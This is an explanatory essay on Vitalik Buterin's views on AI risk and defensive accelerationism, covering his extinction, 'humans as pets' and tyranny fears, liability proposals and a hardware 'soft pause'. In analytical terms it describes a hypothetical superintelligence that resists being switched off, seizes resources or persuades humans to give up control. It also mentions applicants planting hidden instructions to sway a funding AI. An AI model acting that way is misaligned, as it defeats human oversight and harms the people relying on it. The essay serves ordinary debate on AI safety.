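# Vitalik Buterin on AI risk and defensive accelerationism (d/acc)

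## Who is Vitalik Buterin, and why does he think AI is unlike other technologies?

Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-born Canadian programmer and writer, best known as the co-founder of Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers keep in agreement so that no single company or government has to run it. Since 2023 Buterin has also been prominent in the debate over advanced artificial intelligence. He thinks AI could kill everyone, but also that many plans to prevent this would give a few people far too much power. His alternative is d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

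Buterin co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine* in 2011 and created Ethereum at 19 (Roberts, 2023, *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*). Ethereum is built around what its community calls "trustless" security, in which users check code and cryptographic proofs instead of relying on the honesty of whoever operates the system. In an interview for Bankless' *Ethereum's Next Decade* (2025), Buterin said he hoped "trust me" security would one day look as archaic as drinking uncleaned water does now.

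His interest in AI grew out of this work. In a 2014 post on the Ethereum blog, he classified organisations by where they put people and machines. An ordinary firm has people at the centre and the edges. A "decentralized autonomous organisation" has software at the centre that makes decisions by fixed rules, and it hires people at the edges to do what software cannot. Full AI has machines in both places. In 2016 he urged blockchain designers and researchers on extreme risks to read each other's work, because both were trying to constrain systems whose participants might be cleverer than the designers. His early enthusiasm for autonomous software has not extended to autonomous AI. When a developer announced an AI that earned its own upkeep, improved itself and replicated without a human, Buterin replied, "Bro, this is wrong," according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI”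 as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*.

### November 2023

Buterin set out his position in full in the essay *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023 during a quarrel within the technology industry (Buterin, 2023). In October, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which credited markets with driving progress and attacked what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. On 17 November, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Much of the public argument was about whether OpenAI was moving too fast towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

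One side was effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. Its best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". Its followers point to how technology has already improved human welfare and want further benefits sooner, since people die waiting for them. Many accelerationists also fear the measures that might be used to control AI more than AI itself. In a 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that a lot of people's biggest fear about AI is a totalitarian world government. A body strong enough to keep AI under control everywhere might become one.

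The other camp was AI safety, the research and advocacy that aim to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Its most pessimistic group is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stop at human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, and that with present methods those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. MIRI's researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds such a system with anything like today's understanding. Many others in the camp think extinction is less likely. In 2023 many senior AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

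People on both sides of the AI risk debate read Buterin's essay before he published it. His acknowledgements name Nate Soares of MIRI and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's investment firm. Wiblin thought the essay might be the only thing that Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had both shared approvingly.

### The case for technology

One reason for the warm reception is that Buterin begins with a sincere argument for technology. He had recently asked his followers on three platforms whether, if a technology were too dangerous to leave open to everyone, they would prefer a monopoly over it or a ten-year delay. Large majorities chose delay, whichever monopolist he named. Polls of his followers are weak evidence of public opinion, but the result made Buterin worry that people had forgotten the harm that delay causes.

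His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. He told 80,000 Hours that life in Germany was significantly better in 1955 than in 1930, despite everything that happened in between. If biotechnology advances over the next 75 years as computers did over the last 75, he expects results that would now seem utopian. He is sympathetic to e/acc on medical regulation in particular, where he thinks officials count the deaths in a failed trial but overlook the far larger number of people who die while a treatment waits for approval.

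Buterin disagrees with e/acc about what produced these gains. Climate change is his example of something that got worse, and he cites estimates that it could cause a hundred million excess deaths by the end of the century. But he also looks at how people dealt with earlier damage. London's air was lethal in the Great Smog of 1952 and is far cleaner today. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar power became cheap after decades of effort by worried citizens, engineers and public funders. Often, Buterin writes, one version of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, but only when people set out to fix it. He rejects the idea that an inexorable "techno-capital machine" solves these problems on its own.

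This leaves room to choose between technologies, which pure accelerationism does not. Buterin illustrates the point with a cartoon of a traveller at a fork with a bear behind him. One road leads to a bright castle and the other to a dark one, and the traveller will die if he stands still or takes the wrong road.

But the life-expectancy chart is weak evidence about a disaster that nobody survives, which is where Buterin's worry about AI begins. Every disaster on the chart left enough survivors for life expectancy to rise again.

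### A new kind of mind

Buterin argues that AI is unlike other technologies because it is a new type of mind, one that is quickly gaining intelligence and has a serious chance of overtaking human faculties and becoming "the new apex species on the planet". People who dismiss worries about AI usually compare it to the printing press, the telephone and the aeroplane, which all upset the existing order and had frightened opponents who were, on balance, wrong. Buterin accepts that history but thinks AI is comparable to only a few events: the origin of life, multicellular life surpassing single cells, humans surpassing monkeys and, perhaps, the Industrial Revolution, when machines overtook human muscle.

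So it matters a great deal which list AI belongs to, and current products are not enough to tell us. Wiblin suggested that AI could be both a tool and a new species. Buterin agreed, and granted that as of 2024 it had "absolutely been a tool". He expected it to become more than that because machines kept acquiring abilities that people had said only humans had, and he saw no reason for this to stop. He thought future historians would date the start of roughly human-level AI to 2022 or 2023, when, in his view, machines passed the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone.

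That argument is about capability, but an extremely capable machine might still have no goals of its own and do only what people ask. Buterin needs further arguments to show that a powerful AI could be dangerous, and he gives different ones for each of three fears.

### Extinction

Buterin's first fear, which he shares with MIRI, rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that a superintelligent system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and protect itself, because both would help it achieve that goal. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are a predictable threat to the system because they might switch it off. Buterin argues that nobody knows how to prevent this by giving the system a goal of loving and protecting people that wouldn't break down the first time it faced an unexpected situation.

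Buterin considers a hostile superintelligence worse in kind than other catastrophes. Parts of civilisation would survive a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the worst climate scenario and could rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, and even a colony on Mars might not be safe.

Buterin calls the argument a speculative hypothesis and says people should be wary of stories with many steps. But it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny, which he thinks justifies worrying "at least a little bit". That seems a fair assessment. Instrumental convergence shows what a determined goal-seeker would have reason to do, but not that AI companies will build one or that it would win a fight with humanity.

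### Humans as pets

Buterin sees a problem even if superintelligent AI turns out to be friendly. He asked people for any depiction, in fiction or elsewhere, of a future with superintelligence that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Iain Banks, where humans live for centuries in comfort alongside benevolent AIs called Minds. Buterin objects that the Minds run everything, and he sees the humans as pets. When a human character does something important, he argues, they are nearly always acting as a Mind's agent, and a machine could have done it better.

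*Star Trek* shows the opposite arrangement, in which unenhanced humans give orders to brilliant computers. Buterin does not believe it could last, for two reasons. First, a civilisation that lets its machines decide will outperform one that insists on slower and less informed human commanders. Second, the machines could persuade the humans to give up control. He compares this to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. His strong instinct is that the adult, given enough time to talk, could get the child to sign a paper granting the adult's freedom, though he admits he hasn't tested this.

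The persuasion argument is the weaker of the two, because a human slave wants to be free and a machine might not. Competition needs no such desire. People would hand over control one sensible decision at a time, each afraid of falling behind. A binding agreement to keep humans in command could in principle stop the slide, but somebody would have to enforce it on every country and company, and power of that sort is what Buterin fears next. (His own preferred way out, in which humans merge with the machines, comes up later.)

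### Permanent tyranny

Buterin takes the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" as a basic fact about despotism. Rulers of large empires cannot be everywhere or watch everyone, and they depend on local agents who bend their orders, so people keep some freedom. Twentieth-century transport removed much of the protection that distance gave, and he thinks the totalitarian states of the 1940s were partly a result. AI could also remove the limit on how much a ruler can oversee. When he wrote, OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. Buterin fears that the same managerial technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, keep a whole country under control. He notes that a government can already let a protest go ahead, identify the participants by surveillance and quietly go after them later.

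Buterin also argues that robot armies would remove a check on rulers, who have always had to persuade people to fight their wars. He credits people in the chain of command who refused or hesitated at decisive moments with preventing nuclear wars, letting the Berlin Wall open and saving lives during the Holocaust. In his example, a dictator gets drunk at ten in the evening, gets angry with people on Twitter at eleven, and has a robotic invasion fleet across the border before midnight. Such a regime might last forever, because its opponents would have no distant place left to regroup.

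Tyranny requires only AI good enough to sift surveillance data and operate weapons, whereas human extinction and humans living as pets of AI both require superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy therefore still has reason to worry about tyranny. The claim that such a regime could never fall is harder to support, since regimes can also fall when elites split or dictators die.

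Buterin told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence would create a second way to reach the same outcome. The ratio between leader and follower stays constant if rival AI projects all grow exponentially at the same rate, but it increases if their growth rates rise with capability. For example, if two projects start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its current capability, they reach 110 and 10 after 0.9 units of time. The leader has gone from 1.1 times the follower's capability to 11 times. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred, which lets whoever finds it first "take over everything".

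This third fear separates him from much of the AI safety camp. Putting all the power into one trustworthy organisation might deal with the first danger, but he told Wiblin that it would also create a Big Brother that no one could escape.

### His odds and his timelines

People in this debate often state their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Wiblin, Buterin's was around 10% in 2023. In the 2024 interview, Buterin said he had lowered it slightly, to "maybe 9%, maybe 8%".

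His main reason was that progress had slowed. AI seemed to him to have improved more between March 2022 and March 2023 than in the following year, and he suspected that much of the earlier improvement came from the single discovery that developers could spend far more on training. He described this as going from $100 to a billion dollars, an increase nobody could repeat. Wiblin doubted that money was yet much of a constraint for the largest companies. Buterin also saw some signs that AI companies had become more careful, though he was not convinced, and he was glad that AI risk was no longer "an obscure nerd interest".

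The first of these reasons is weaker now, as he would probably agree. "In 2024, we were dealing with chatbots," he writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), published on 28 November 2026. "In 2026, we are proving the Riemann Hypothesis." The 8 or 9% is therefore his estimate from early 2024 and should not be taken as his current one.

Others give much higher estimates. Hinton once suggested a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, according to MIRI. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares sees a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left. These figures cover different periods and sometimes different events, so they are only roughly comparable.

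A risk near 10% is hard to act on. Wiblin observed that at one in a thousand, the benefits of speed would easily outweigh the risk, and at one in two, carrying on would be crazy. In between, the answer is unclear. Buterin compared this to COVID, which he thought was so hard politically because it was only moderately deadly. If it had killed 45% of those infected, he said, everyone would have agreed to close everything down.

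Buterin has consistently been unsure how soon very powerful AI will arrive. In the 2024 interview he said that the scenarios in which "all's gonna go to hell within five years" had become less likely than a year before. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) mentions "three-year timelines until AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) as part of an objection from AI safety critics, which he states in order to answer it. In January 2025 some readers thought he had changed his mind, and BeInCrypto reported the line as his own view. According to RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), he posted on X on 11 July 2026 about the divide between people who expect superintelligence before 2040 and people who regard AI as one more technology, and said he did not know which side would be right.

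By November 2026, the two schools of thought Buterin described had shorter timelines. One expects a revolution on the scale of industrialisation or the internet, with AI not yet replacing everything humans do. The other thinks AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. He claimed "medium confidence" in his own views and called anyone with more than that "totally crazy". Given this uncertainty, he has reason to look for measures that would help on either timeline. He named some in the July post, including better cryptography and software with a mathematical proof that it works as intended.

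## What is defensive accelerationism, and can defence keep up with attack?

Better cryptography and provably correct software are part of a larger programme that Buterin named d/acc in his 2023 essay. It starts from the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack in a given field compared with how easy it is to defend. Buterin argues that people are safer and freer where defence is easy, which is why d/acc favours protective technologies that need no central authority.

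### Mountains and castles

Switzerland is Buterin's main example. Its cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major decisions, and many residents don't know who the president is. Good political strategy helped the country survive, but so did its mountains, which make it hard to invade. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the political scientist James C. Scott described peoples who lived beyond the reach of states. His contrasting example is the open Eurasian steppe, where defence is hard. In his January 2025 essay, Buterin expects such conditions to lead to a war of all against all and then to rule by the strongest, because frightened people accept a protector who then stays in power.

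The geography is only suggestive, since Afghanistan is mountainous too and the Netherlands is flat. Email, which Buterin also mentions, seems to me a better example. Spam is so cheap to send and so hard to filter that most people moved to a few large providers without anyone forcing them to, and anyone who runs a private mail server now struggles to get messages delivered.

Castles complicate a simple version of the theory. A castle protected a lord so well that he could defy the king while taxing the peasants outside. Buterin says he wants defence like Switzerland's, not feudalism's, so it matters to him who gets the protection, and "decentralized" in the name refers to this concern.

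Buterin also prefers defence because he thinks groups are much worse at responding together to harms than to benefits. He drew this conclusion from Gitcoin Grants, which supports open-source software through quadratic funding, a matching scheme that favours projects with many small donors over projects with a few large ones. After some Twitter influencers did very well in the fourth round, which annoyed people, he proposed that donors in the next round could also pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding, and "lots of people hated it". He thinks this difficulty is why even democratic organisations often leave decisions about harms to a small board. Defensive tools reduce the number of these decisions. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease, and if computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch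 a hacker.

### What Buterin adds to an older idea

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In 2022, researchers at Oxford developed this into a principle for governments and research funders, in a paper that Buterin credits. Buterin's own addition is mostly about power. A world government could follow Bostrom's advice by building and running all the defences itself, but Buterin wants defences that work even if the people or AIs in charge turn out to be bad.

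In 2025 Buterin defended the combination by describing what goes wrong when one part is missing. Without "defensive", it becomes a decentralised form of e/acc. Spreading powerful tools widely may prevent one group from ruling the world, but if the tools favour attack, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent control by offering protection from it. Spreading the tools also does nothing to stop AIs from displacing humans in general.

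Defence that isn't decentralized leads towards schemes such as the "freedom tag", a hypothetical device that everyone would wear and that would upload video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He cites COVID, writing that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The claim about the pandemic's origin is still disputed. The WHO's delay is better evidence, because one body's mistake about how a disease spreads can misdirect precautions everywhere.

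Dropping "acceleration" leaves people trying to hold technology back. Buterin thinks this gives up too much, for the reasons he gave in 2023, and is unstable because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He grants that restraint sometimes works for a while, citing nuclear non-proliferation. But non-proliferation has lasted more than half a century, which is long compared with the timescales discussed in the AI debate.

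### Atoms and bits

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four domains. He first separates the physical world from the digital one, then divides the physical world by scale.

At the large scale, Buterin cares more about infrastructure that keeps working when supplies stop than about missile shields. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, not from the initial blast and radiation. Solar panels with batteries can keep a town running when the grid fails, and the satellite network Starlink helped keep Ukraine online after Russia's invasion. But Starlink is a poor example of decentralisation, because a single company owns it and can decide where it works.

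At the small scale, defence means protecting people from disease. Buterin's fund Balvi, which he set up after a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, supports work on COVID and other airborne infections and requires its projects to be open source. It has backed the vaccine groups RaDVaC and PopVax, research into the causes of Long COVID, very cheap molecular tests, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of an epidemic. The model is the 19th-century engineering that defeated cholera by cleaning the water. Filters and ventilation could do something similar for air, since they remove viruses from a room whether or not the people in it are careful. Buterin would like the world to be able to go from the first cases to a locally made nasal spray vaccine within a month.

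Buterin divides the digital world by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. If somebody breaks into a wallet, the attacker is obvious, and he calls protection against this cyber defence. Modern phones, for example, contain a small secure chip that can stay safe even if an attacker takes over the rest of the device, and browsers run programs in a sandbox that keeps them away from the user's files. Secure chips require people to trust the manufacturer, and in 2025 he argued for open hardware that outsiders can inspect, so that users can check what a chip does.

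Zero-knowledge proofs are his favourite tool in this domain. They let someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a government signs the data in a passport's chip, and a phone can use that signature to prove its owner's citizenship without revealing who they are. To stop one person from registering twice, the software can also compute a code from the passport and the website's name. The same passport always produces the same code on that site, but the code does not reveal whose passport it is. At Zuzalu, a gathering in Montenegro in 2023, hundreds of people used an application called Zupass to prove they were residents and to vote anonymously. These proofs matter for d/acc because websites otherwise fight spam by demanding identification or blocking whole countries.

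Buterin uses "info defence" for cases where people disagree about who the attacker is, as they do over misinformation. He likes Community Notes, the system on X in which users add corrections to other users' posts. Its algorithm estimates each rater's leanings from past ratings, and publishes a note only if it has enough support that those leanings don't explain. This generally means that people who usually disagree found the note helpful, whereas a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp win. Buterin also likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. During the fight over Sam Altman's job at OpenAI, the market on the outcome helped him judge how much each new revelation mattered. He admits that most such markets have too few traders to be reliable, and suggests that AIs could trade in them.

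The word "defence" doesn't fit all of this well, and Buterin concedes that critics could accuse him of "shoehorning". Some of these tools help well-meaning people agree, with no attacker involved. In 2025 he added a third dimension to his chart, from "survive" to "thrive", and argued that the same research often serves both. For instance, cheap medical imaging could help treat the effects of a virus and connect brains to computers.

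### The pandemic of 2042

Buterin describes the programme at work most fully in a short story in his 2025 essay. In 2042 a new virus appears. Simulations suggest it would have been five times worse than COVID if it had appeared twenty years earlier. Prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Within a day of scientists sequencing the virus, pocket air testers have an update that detects it. Most people do nothing and rely on filtered air, while a man with an immune condition gets advice from an AI on his own device about which restaurants are safest. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The pandemic is over two months later without any mandates.

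Let R be the average number of people each case would infect with the filters running but nobody following the protocol. If 60% of infected people follow the protocol and infect nobody, while the rest behave as usual, each case infects 0.4 × R others on average. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1, so the filters must bring R below 2.5. For a virus that would infect ten people per case in unfiltered air, they would need to prevent more than three quarters of infections.

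This calculation is simplified, and the real requirement is probably stricter, because people infect others before they test positive and masks leak. If those who follow the protocol still cause a quarter of the infections they otherwise would, transmission falls to 55% instead of 40%, and the filters must bring R below about 1.8. People who ignore the protocol may also spend their time with each other, in which case the virus could keep spreading among them. Still, the calculation supports Buterin's emphasis on passive measures, because voluntary behaviour is enough only if filters in buildings have already achieved most of the reduction in R.

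### Who pays for defence?

Defensive technologies such as filters need buyers. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023), a researcher at the Astera Institute, admires Buterin's vision but thinks it leaves out how to make safety more profitable. He argues that safety is often a public good, which benefits people who haven't paid for it, so markets supply too little. The makers of COVID vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

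Buterin largely accepts the problem. Some of Balvi's grantees have built successful businesses on open source, but he notes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and hardware, are still proprietary. Avoiding central control also rules out many of the usual ways to make money. He has therefore spent years designing ways to fund public goods, and he acknowledges their faults. Quadratic funding, for example, turned into a popularity contest that rewarded the applications users see and neglected the little-known software those applications depend on.

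His newer method, deep funding, begins with a graph of which projects depend on which others. Jurors compare two projects' contributions to a third, so they don't have to estimate what a project is worth to humanity. People answer that kind of question badly. In one well-known study, respondents offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Suppose the jurors' answers imply that 30% of a wallet's value comes from a cryptography library, and that half of the library's value comes from a mathematics package. The package then gets 15% of the credit for the wallet.

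A large graph has far too many links for jurors to judge, so AI models estimate them all, and anyone may submit a model. The jurors carefully judge a small random sample, and the system combines the models using the weights that best match the jury's answers. Buterin describes the AIs as the engine and the humans as the steering wheel. If any link might be in the sample, a model's owner gains little by estimating the easy ones well and cheating on the lucrative ones. But the system's estimates can't be more reliable than the jury's judgments, and a small sample could miss a rare and expensive lie.

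Deep funding is related to what Buterin calls info finance, which means starting with a question people want answered and designing a market to answer it. In September 2025 he warned that if a single AI model allocates money, people will fill their applications with hidden instructions telling it to pay them. He preferred the info finance approach, with an open market of models in which anyone can demand a spot check by a human jury. His warning seems right to me, because every cheat can practise on the same model if only one makes the decisions. A trick that fools one of several competing models may not fool the others, and a spot check can expose it.

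### Objections to the programme

Even with enough money, funders would have to know which technologies are defensive. Nielsen thinks this is surprisingly difficult because most technologies have more than one use. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive. A vaccine saves lives, but a government could kill people in another country by withholding it. Buterin replies that "freedom" and "equality" are also imprecise, and people still find them useful. That is enough for clear cases such as air filters, but it helps less with AI that finds flaws in software, because owners can use the same tool to fix the flaws that attackers use to exploit them.

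Nielsen also doubts that open source gives most people much control. He can in principle modify his browser, but in practice he is "stuck with what [he's] given", and only a tiny fraction of humanity has the skill to do better. He thinks superintelligent AI might return some of that control to users, though not much, because even specifying what one wants takes skill.

Nielsen worries most about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. If none exist, he finds d/acc very sensible. If some do, he thinks the only workable protection may be for nobody to discover them, and a programme of building things faster offers no way to prevent their discovery. I find this hard to answer, because defence can improve a great deal and still lose if attack becomes easy enough.

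A hostile superintelligence raises a similar problem, because people usually learn to defend themselves by surviving earlier attacks, and they may not survive this one. Buterin replies by asking how such an AI would take over. It might hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, and his cyber, bio and info defences each address one of these methods. This is a reasonable way to make a takeover harder, but it covers only methods humans have thought of. In 2023 he conceded that his defensive technologies did not yet address superintelligence, and he later said the most compelling objection he had received was that there may be no time to build them.

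### The evidence of 2026

Computer security has been the hardest test of d/acc. In *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, Chaliasos (2026), writing for the security firm zkSecurity, says that AI-assisted bug finding and attack development went from an interesting experiment to practical use in late 2025. The number of exploits began to rise. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all, so making bugs easier to find might seem to make secure software a hopeless goal.

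Buterin disagrees. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he wrote on 18 May 2026 that he had "a much more optimistic take", largely because of AI-assisted formal verification. A programmer who uses formal verification states mathematically what the code should do, and a computer checks a proof that it always does so. Testing can't establish this, because even a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, but one proof covers all of them. The obstacle has been labour. The team that verified seL4, an operating-system core of under 10,000 lines, spent about 20 person-years on the work. If AI can write the proofs, the work would take far less labour, and nobody would have to trust the AI because a small, separate program checks each step.

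Most software will not be formally verified soon. Buterin proposes verifying a small core, such as the part that holds the keys to a wallet, and sandboxing the less important code around it so that a flaw there does little damage. I think verification is the best argument for d/acc in any domain, because a valid proof removes whole classes of flaws for attacker and defender alike. Its weak point is the specification, since code that provably meets a wrong specification can still be unsafe.

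The latest news about cryptography is troubling, because this is the field where defenders have had the clearest advantage. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reports in *AI #197* that by 3 December 2026 the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning codes designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz told readers to upgrade but was still waiting for the situation to become clearer.

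Formal verification would not help with a break of this kind. The widely used RSA system relies on very large numbers being hard to factor. If someone learns to factor them quickly, a program that implements RSA perfectly will still match its specification but will no longer protect anything. Replacement codes exist, but defenders must update a vast number of machines before attackers can break the old ones. Mowshowitz thinks some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. On that view, defenders have time to prepare partly because power is concentrated, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for Buterin.

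Buterin still supports the programme. His late November essay calls for wider defensive capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

### A movement of sorts

d/acc has also become a banner for people other than Buterin. In November 2024, Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, held a one-day d/acc summit, where he gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision*. The themes ran from cryptocurrency security and biological defence to longevity and physical resilience. Buterin was pleased that specialists in such different fields seemed to enjoy each other's work, and compared it favourably with the operas he had to sit through at school. Entrepreneur First, which helps people to found companies, started a programme called def/acc for founders working on defensive technology, and 80,000 Hours advertised it alongside its interview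 with Buterin. The name has travelled further than he would like, though. By January 2025 he had come across people who called themselves d/acc and described their focus as "OFFENSE".

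## What would he do if superintelligence were only a few years away?

Buterin's critics in the AI safety camp argued that, with perhaps six years until superintelligence, laws were also needed to slow the dangerous work. He found their objection about time compelling because it takes years to fit air filters around the world or rewrite the software that runs power grids. He admitted that in 2023 he had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In January 2025 he therefore set out the regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where the risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away.

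### Two cautions about regulation

Buterin first cautions that lawmakers write rules for the AI of the day. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety measures before the release of any model that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from an existing one. It would also have made developers liable if they took too little care. Many opponents called the bill a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because even Llama 3, Meta's leading free model, probably fell below the thresholds. But the Chinese company DeepSeek then spent only about $6 million to train v3, which was about as good as the best models available. With newer models such as OpenAI's o1, costs were also shifting from training to use, so training cost became a poorer guide to what a model could do.

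Buterin also cautions that a government that regulates AI will by default exempt its own armed forces and the companies that work closely with them. He thinks that if a superintelligence does destroy the world, a military will most likely be responsible, because militaries are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. A safety law could therefore fail to restrain the groups he worries about most.

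### Liability

Buterin's first answer is to let people sue for the damage AI causes. Courts can apply liability to harms that nobody foresaw, so liability should stay useful longer than a cost threshold, though it doesn't solve the problem of militaries. He considers four groups that could be held liable. The choice among them matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

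| Who is liable | What they would have reason to do | Could they pay? | If the model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Choose AI that keeps to their instructions | Companies often could, individuals often couldn't | Liability still applies if a court can identify the user |
| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | Watch for dangerous uses | Usually | There is no deployer if users run the model themselves |
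| Developers | Make models safer before release | The largest could, up to a point | They lose control on release, though removing safeguards takes some work |
| Owners of equipment that an AI hacks | Secure their computers and laboratories | Often | It makes no difference which model did the hacking |

Buterin thinks making users liable gives the best incentives, since the user decides what the AI does. People liable for an AI's actions will want one that responds to them regularly. He calls this building "mecha suits for the human mind" rather than new forms of self-sustaining life. Placing liability close to the point of use also gives companies less reason to close their models, check everyone's identity or lock out whole regions.

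The usual objection to holding users liable is that a user may be poor or anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is neither, so developers would still want to sell products that keep their customers out of court. But he accepts that somebody with money must also be responsible, and finds it reasonable to include deployers and developers. His principle is a "tax" on control. A company may build something it doesn't control, but if it keeps control, it must use perhaps 20% of that control for purposes the law sets. This is lenient towards developers who give their models away, which he thought was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed.

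Liability for owners of hacked equipment is the most original of the four and the closest to d/acc. If an AI broke into a laboratory and used its machines to make a virus, the laboratory's owner would have to pay. The threat of a lawsuit would give everyone with dangerous equipment a reason to secure it before an attack, though it seems harsh to sue the victim of a break-in.

Lawsuits are a much weaker deterrent against the disaster Buterin fears most, human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. A company worth $100 billion also can't lose more than that, even if it causes a thousand times as much damage. Lawsuits over smaller accidents could still teach companies to be careful, if those accidents happen first.

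### The soft pause

If Buterin became convinced that liability was not "muscular" enough, he would favor what he calls a soft pause, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment to give people time to prepare. A basic version would require owners to register AI hardware and let inspectors verify where it is. He also describes a more advanced version that uses cryptography.

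Manufacturers would put a trusted chip in all new industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. All three would normally sign, but if AI close to superintelligence began to do things that risked catastrophe, any one of them could withhold its signature, and the hardware would stop within about a week.

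The same signatures would work on every device, so the bodies could not keep an army's machines running without also keeping everyone else's on. The trusted chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would prevent the bodies from secretly giving them to a favoured user. Buterin thinks a purely legal shutdown would be easier to weaken, because officials could write in exceptions for the military. He also expects the nuisance of going online every week to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to laptops.

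The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, computing power grows tenfold in about two and a half years, so a 90% cut would undo about two and a half years of growth, and a 99% cut about five. This assumes that the total stock of computing power grows at the same rate as sales. Sales grew faster in 2023, so the stock has probably been growing faster than 2.5-fold a year, and the cuts would then undo somewhat fewer years of growth.

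### Would it work?

The same arithmetic suggests the scheme might arrive late, because chips already in data centres have no trusted component. Suppose total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and every chip made from today has the component. The old chips would still provide 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two, falling to 10% only after two and a half. Owners would retire some of them sooner, but engineers would first have to design the component and governments agree on it. If superintelligence were three years away, the pause would barely be ready, and inspectors would have to find and switch off many older machines by ordinary means.

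Better algorithms would also weaken the effect over time. If researchers learned each year to get the same results from a third of the computing, then after a 90% cut the remaining hardware could do 30% of the original work after one year and 90% after two. After a 99% cut, it could do only 9% after two years. So a 90% cut might be enough for a one-year pause, but a two-year pause would need a cut closer to 99%.

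A state that refused to take part could keep its chips running and gain on everyone else. Buterin suggests random inspections and wants equal limits for all countries. He contrasts this with former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks that plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralisation. Equal limits would be easier for a rival to accept, but inspections don't help with a country that never signs.

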